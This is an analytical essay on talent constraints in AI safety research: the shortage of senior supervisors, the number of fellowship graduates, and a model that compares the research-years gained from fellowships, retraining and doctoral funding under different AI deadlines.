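In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. He concluded that the main constraint on technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even an organisation with money to hire could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell.

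Organisations that can't supervise newcomers hire people who need little supervision. A bad hire would also do them serious harm, so they rely heavily on whether a trusted colleague has worked with the candidate. Fellowships can therefore help with hiring even if they teach little, because a mentor watches each fellow for three months. Some interviewees thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only when closely supervised. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

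AI has so far made the shortage of supervisors worse. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers could spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, but juniors often accepted it and left someone else to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

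These are one interviewer's impressions rather than counts. MATS chose the organisations and runs a fellowship itself, and it had not formally checked how accurate the hiring predictions in its 2024 report had been. But Wilmers and colleagues used company data and found much the same shift at Anthropic.

Some large organisations had people able to supervise, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring. Training more candidates would not have helped them.

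### Is there room for more people?

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet some of these don't fill all their places. Either few applicants are good enough, or the selectors can't recognise those who are. Żurek thinks chance decides many of these cases, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well.

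Nobody seems to publish the figures needed to test whether the field can absorb so many people: how many alignment posts employers fill each year, how long vacancies stay open and how many suitable candidates each one attracts. Żurek could not even find a reliable recent estimate of how many people work in AI safety, and the best she had was from 2023. For bioinformatics in the 1990s, economists could at least count job adverts in *Science*.

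As an invented example, suppose 2,000 different people finish fellowships in a year and three-quarters of them want a job in the field. If the field employs 4,000 people and 5 percent leave each year, it would have to grow by about a third that year to hire all 1,500. Small teams have grown faster. Żurek notes that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. But it's much harder for a whole field to grow by a third every year, especially if supervisors are already short of time.

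There is still a reasonable case for more entrants. Some create jobs for others, and MATS says that 10 percent of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. Others could become research managers, who do not need to be great researchers and whom Żurek considers especially hard to find. The field also lacks people to run organisations and award grants, and a fellowship may be the easiest place for such people to learn the subject.

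More money may be coming too. Żurek expected an Anthropic IPO to bring in more money than funders could manage, and by November the company had filed for one. But only 30 to 60 people worldwide award grants in AI safety, so the money could arrive well before the jobs it would fund.

Żurek thinks additional programmes would be useful if they recruit more senior people or fill particular gaps, such as AI security. Her conclusion fits the interviews, although she had been in the field for only four months and much of her material came from MATS.

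### Counting research-years before a deadline

The arithmetic used earlier counted the researchers a programme adds. If there is a deadline, what matters is how long they work before it:

research-years gained = N × (p1 − p0) × (T − L) − S

N × (p1 − p0) is again the number of researchers added, before accounting for displacement. T is the number of years left in which new human researchers still matter, and L is the lag from the funder's decision to full-time research. If L is longer than T, the trainees contribute nothing. S is the number of years of research that supervisors give up to teach the trainees.

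The figures in this table are invented, though the fellowship's 15 additional researchers per 100 trainees match the estimate for NIH's Associate Training Program. The last three columns give the research-years gained from 100 trainees.

| | Added researchers | Lag | Supervisors' time | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month mentored fellowship | 15 | 1 year | 5 years | 25 | 55 | 130 |
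| Retraining experienced people | 30 | 1.5 years | 5 years | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| Doctoral funding | 40 | 6 years | 5 a year, 28 in all | −13 | −23 | 132 |

With three years left, for example, the fellowship gains 15 × (3 − 1) − 5, or 25 research-years. The one-year lag covers recruiting fellows and the time they spend looking for a job afterwards.

Experienced people do best in the model at all three deadlines because of the assumption that most of them would otherwise have stayed in their old jobs. Another assumption is that they need less supervision once hired, so 30 of them take up no more of a senior researcher's time than 15 fellows do. No alignment programme has tested either assumption. Experienced people also expect higher pay, and low pay probably put computer scientists off the bioinformatics awards.

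The doctoral figure is the most generous, because it assumes that funding brings 40 of every 100 students into alignment from other subjects. If most of the students would have worked on alignment anyway, doctoral funding might add only a few researchers per 100, as NSF's fellowships seem to have done. It would then never add as many researchers as the short fellowship, however long the deadline.

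The table may also undervalue supervisors' time. If a year of a senior researcher's work is worth three of a newcomer's, the gains over three years fall from 25 to 15 for the fellowship and from 40 to 30 for experienced people. The model also leaves out displacement. If two-thirds of the fellowship's additional entrants displace someone, its gain over three years falls to 5, and weighting supervisors' time threefold as well would turn that gain into a loss.

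### When the slow option wins

On these figures, doctoral funding overtakes the fellowship if the deadline is just under ten years away, and overtakes retraining if it is nearly 22 years away. A funder who doesn't know the deadline should calculate the gain for each possible date and average the results, instead of averaging the dates first.

Halstead's August forecast gives one possible set of weights, roughly a 60 percent chance that T is 3, a 20 percent chance that it is 5 and a 20 percent chance that it is 10. These weights may be too pessimistic for the evidence available in August, since human researchers would still matter for a while after AI had taken over the coding. But Halstead has since moved to earlier dates.

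With those weights, the expected gain is 52 research-years for the fellowship, 94 for retraining and 14 for doctoral funding. The average deadline is 4.8 years, and a funder who used only that figure would expect doctoral funding to lose 22 research-years. The expected gains for the fellowship and retraining are the same under either method. Doctoral funding does better when its results are averaged across the possible deadlines, because it loses only the supervisors' time if the deadline is early but can gain a great deal if it is late.

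The possibility of a long deadline can therefore determine which programme has the highest expected gain. The experts' median of 2050 is about 24 years away. With that much time, 100 doctoral students add 692 research-years, compared with 670 for retraining and 340 for the fellowship. If the deadline must be either 3 or 24 years away, doctoral funding has a higher expected gain than the fellowship when the chance of 24 years is above about 10 percent, and a higher expected gain than retraining when that chance is above about 70 percent.

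A funder should still start with fast programmes rather than doctorates. If the deadline is 24 years away, the doctoral programme would lose only 80 of its 692 research-years by waiting two years for better evidence. If the deadline is three years away, the same wait would leave the fellowship with no research time. The exception is when universities need the intervening years to hire supervisors.

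Short programmes also bring in more people for the same money, as long as they can grow. At the rate NSF paid in 2021, a doctorate costs about $258,000, as much as nine or ten MATS places. The money for 40 additional doctoral researchers would bring in more than 140 people if it were spent on fellowships, but the field might not have jobs or mentors for them. Over a long enough period, doctoral funding would add more researchers if more than about 72 percent of the additional fellows displaced someone and the doctoral graduates displaced nobody.

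If university professors can supervise alignment students without taking time from the field's few senior researchers, doctoral programmes add teaching capacity that fellowships can't get. The professors would need to know enough about alignment to supervise them well.

### What the model leaves out

Doctoral students do research before they graduate. If they begin after two years of courses and work at half the rate of a trained researcher, as assumed earlier, doctoral funding gains 29 research-years by year 5 instead of losing 23, and gains 204 by year 10. Under these assumptions, it overtakes the fellowship after about seven years instead of ten, and its average under Halstead's weights rises from 14 to 46, close to the fellowship's 52. Counting research done during training adds only about two research-years to the fellowship, because the fellowship lasts three months.

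The correction assumes the students work on useful problems from their third year. Students who have to finish a project their supervisor chose three years earlier may contribute much less, particularly in a subject that changes this quickly.

The model also treats all researchers as equally productive. If one additional researcher in 20 is worth 20 ordinary ones, the average worth of an additional researcher almost doubles. This would not change which programme does best unless one of them finds or trains more exceptional people. A doctorate gives students more time to learn how to choose research problems, the skill the interviewees considered most elusive. But experienced scientists may already have it, and a funder can look for evidence of it in their past work.

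AI could make some research skills obsolete long before it makes all human researchers unnecessary. If five years remain but AI takes over well-defined experiments after two, a fellowship that trained people only for those experiments would gain 10 research-years instead of 55. The interviewees' forecast of two to five years makes this a serious possibility, and OpenAI's research intern suggests that it has partly happened. A fellow who learns to judge AI's work would remain useful for longer.

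On the other hand, if AI makes each researcher more productive, that is a reason to train people soon. If a researcher's output doubles every year for three years, fellows who start work after the first year produce as much in the next two years as they would have in six at the original rate. Their supervisors do most of their teaching in the first year, when each hour of it displaces the least research. Later, senior researchers may become less willing to teach, just as their field gets more money, because time with a newcomer might take them away from directing dozens of AI agents.

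Some trainees may make AI more capable instead of safer, as a few of the fellowship alumni in Clay's data may have done. Suppose a programme sends three additional people per 100 into such work, and each year of it cancels five years of alignment research. With three years left and a one-year lag, the programme would lose 30 research-years, more than the fellowship's whole gain of 25. The harm per person is a guess, and people disagree about whether such work is harmful at all. The risk could be greater for experienced engineers, because the labs also want their skills for other work.

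A training programme could reduce this risk by tying some of its support to alignment work. Requiring graduates to work for a particular employer would be riskier, as CyberCorps showed.

### Which parts resemble a wartime course?

Alignment has some of the conditions that let the Army train weather officers in under a year. Many programmers, physicists and mathematicians already have related skills, and thousands of people apply to programmes. Money has also been available, although Żurek thinks well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving withdrew its support, the field could suffer much as physics did when it lost defence money, and people still in training would suffer most.

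Alignment lacks two other conditions, a settled syllabus and enough supervisors. It has no settled syllabus because researchers still disagree about which problems to work on and which methods can solve them. New graduates can't make up for the shortage of supervisors as they did in the weather course, and a funder can't fix it by paying for more places. Experienced scientists from other fields might ease the shortage sooner than students could, if they can learn enough about alignment to supervise within a year or two.

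Information security comes closer to the wartime conditions. It has established methods and many experienced practitioners, and AI companies need people to protect their models from theft. In an analysis Żurek cites, nearly half of the AI-lab posts on 80,000 Hours' job board were for people with security skills, but she found very few programmes that train people for AI security. A short conversion course could be enough, because security professionals would mostly apply what they know to a new kind of system. That would help to secure AI systems, which is different from producing researchers who can align them. Żurek points out that AI is quickly changing security work too.
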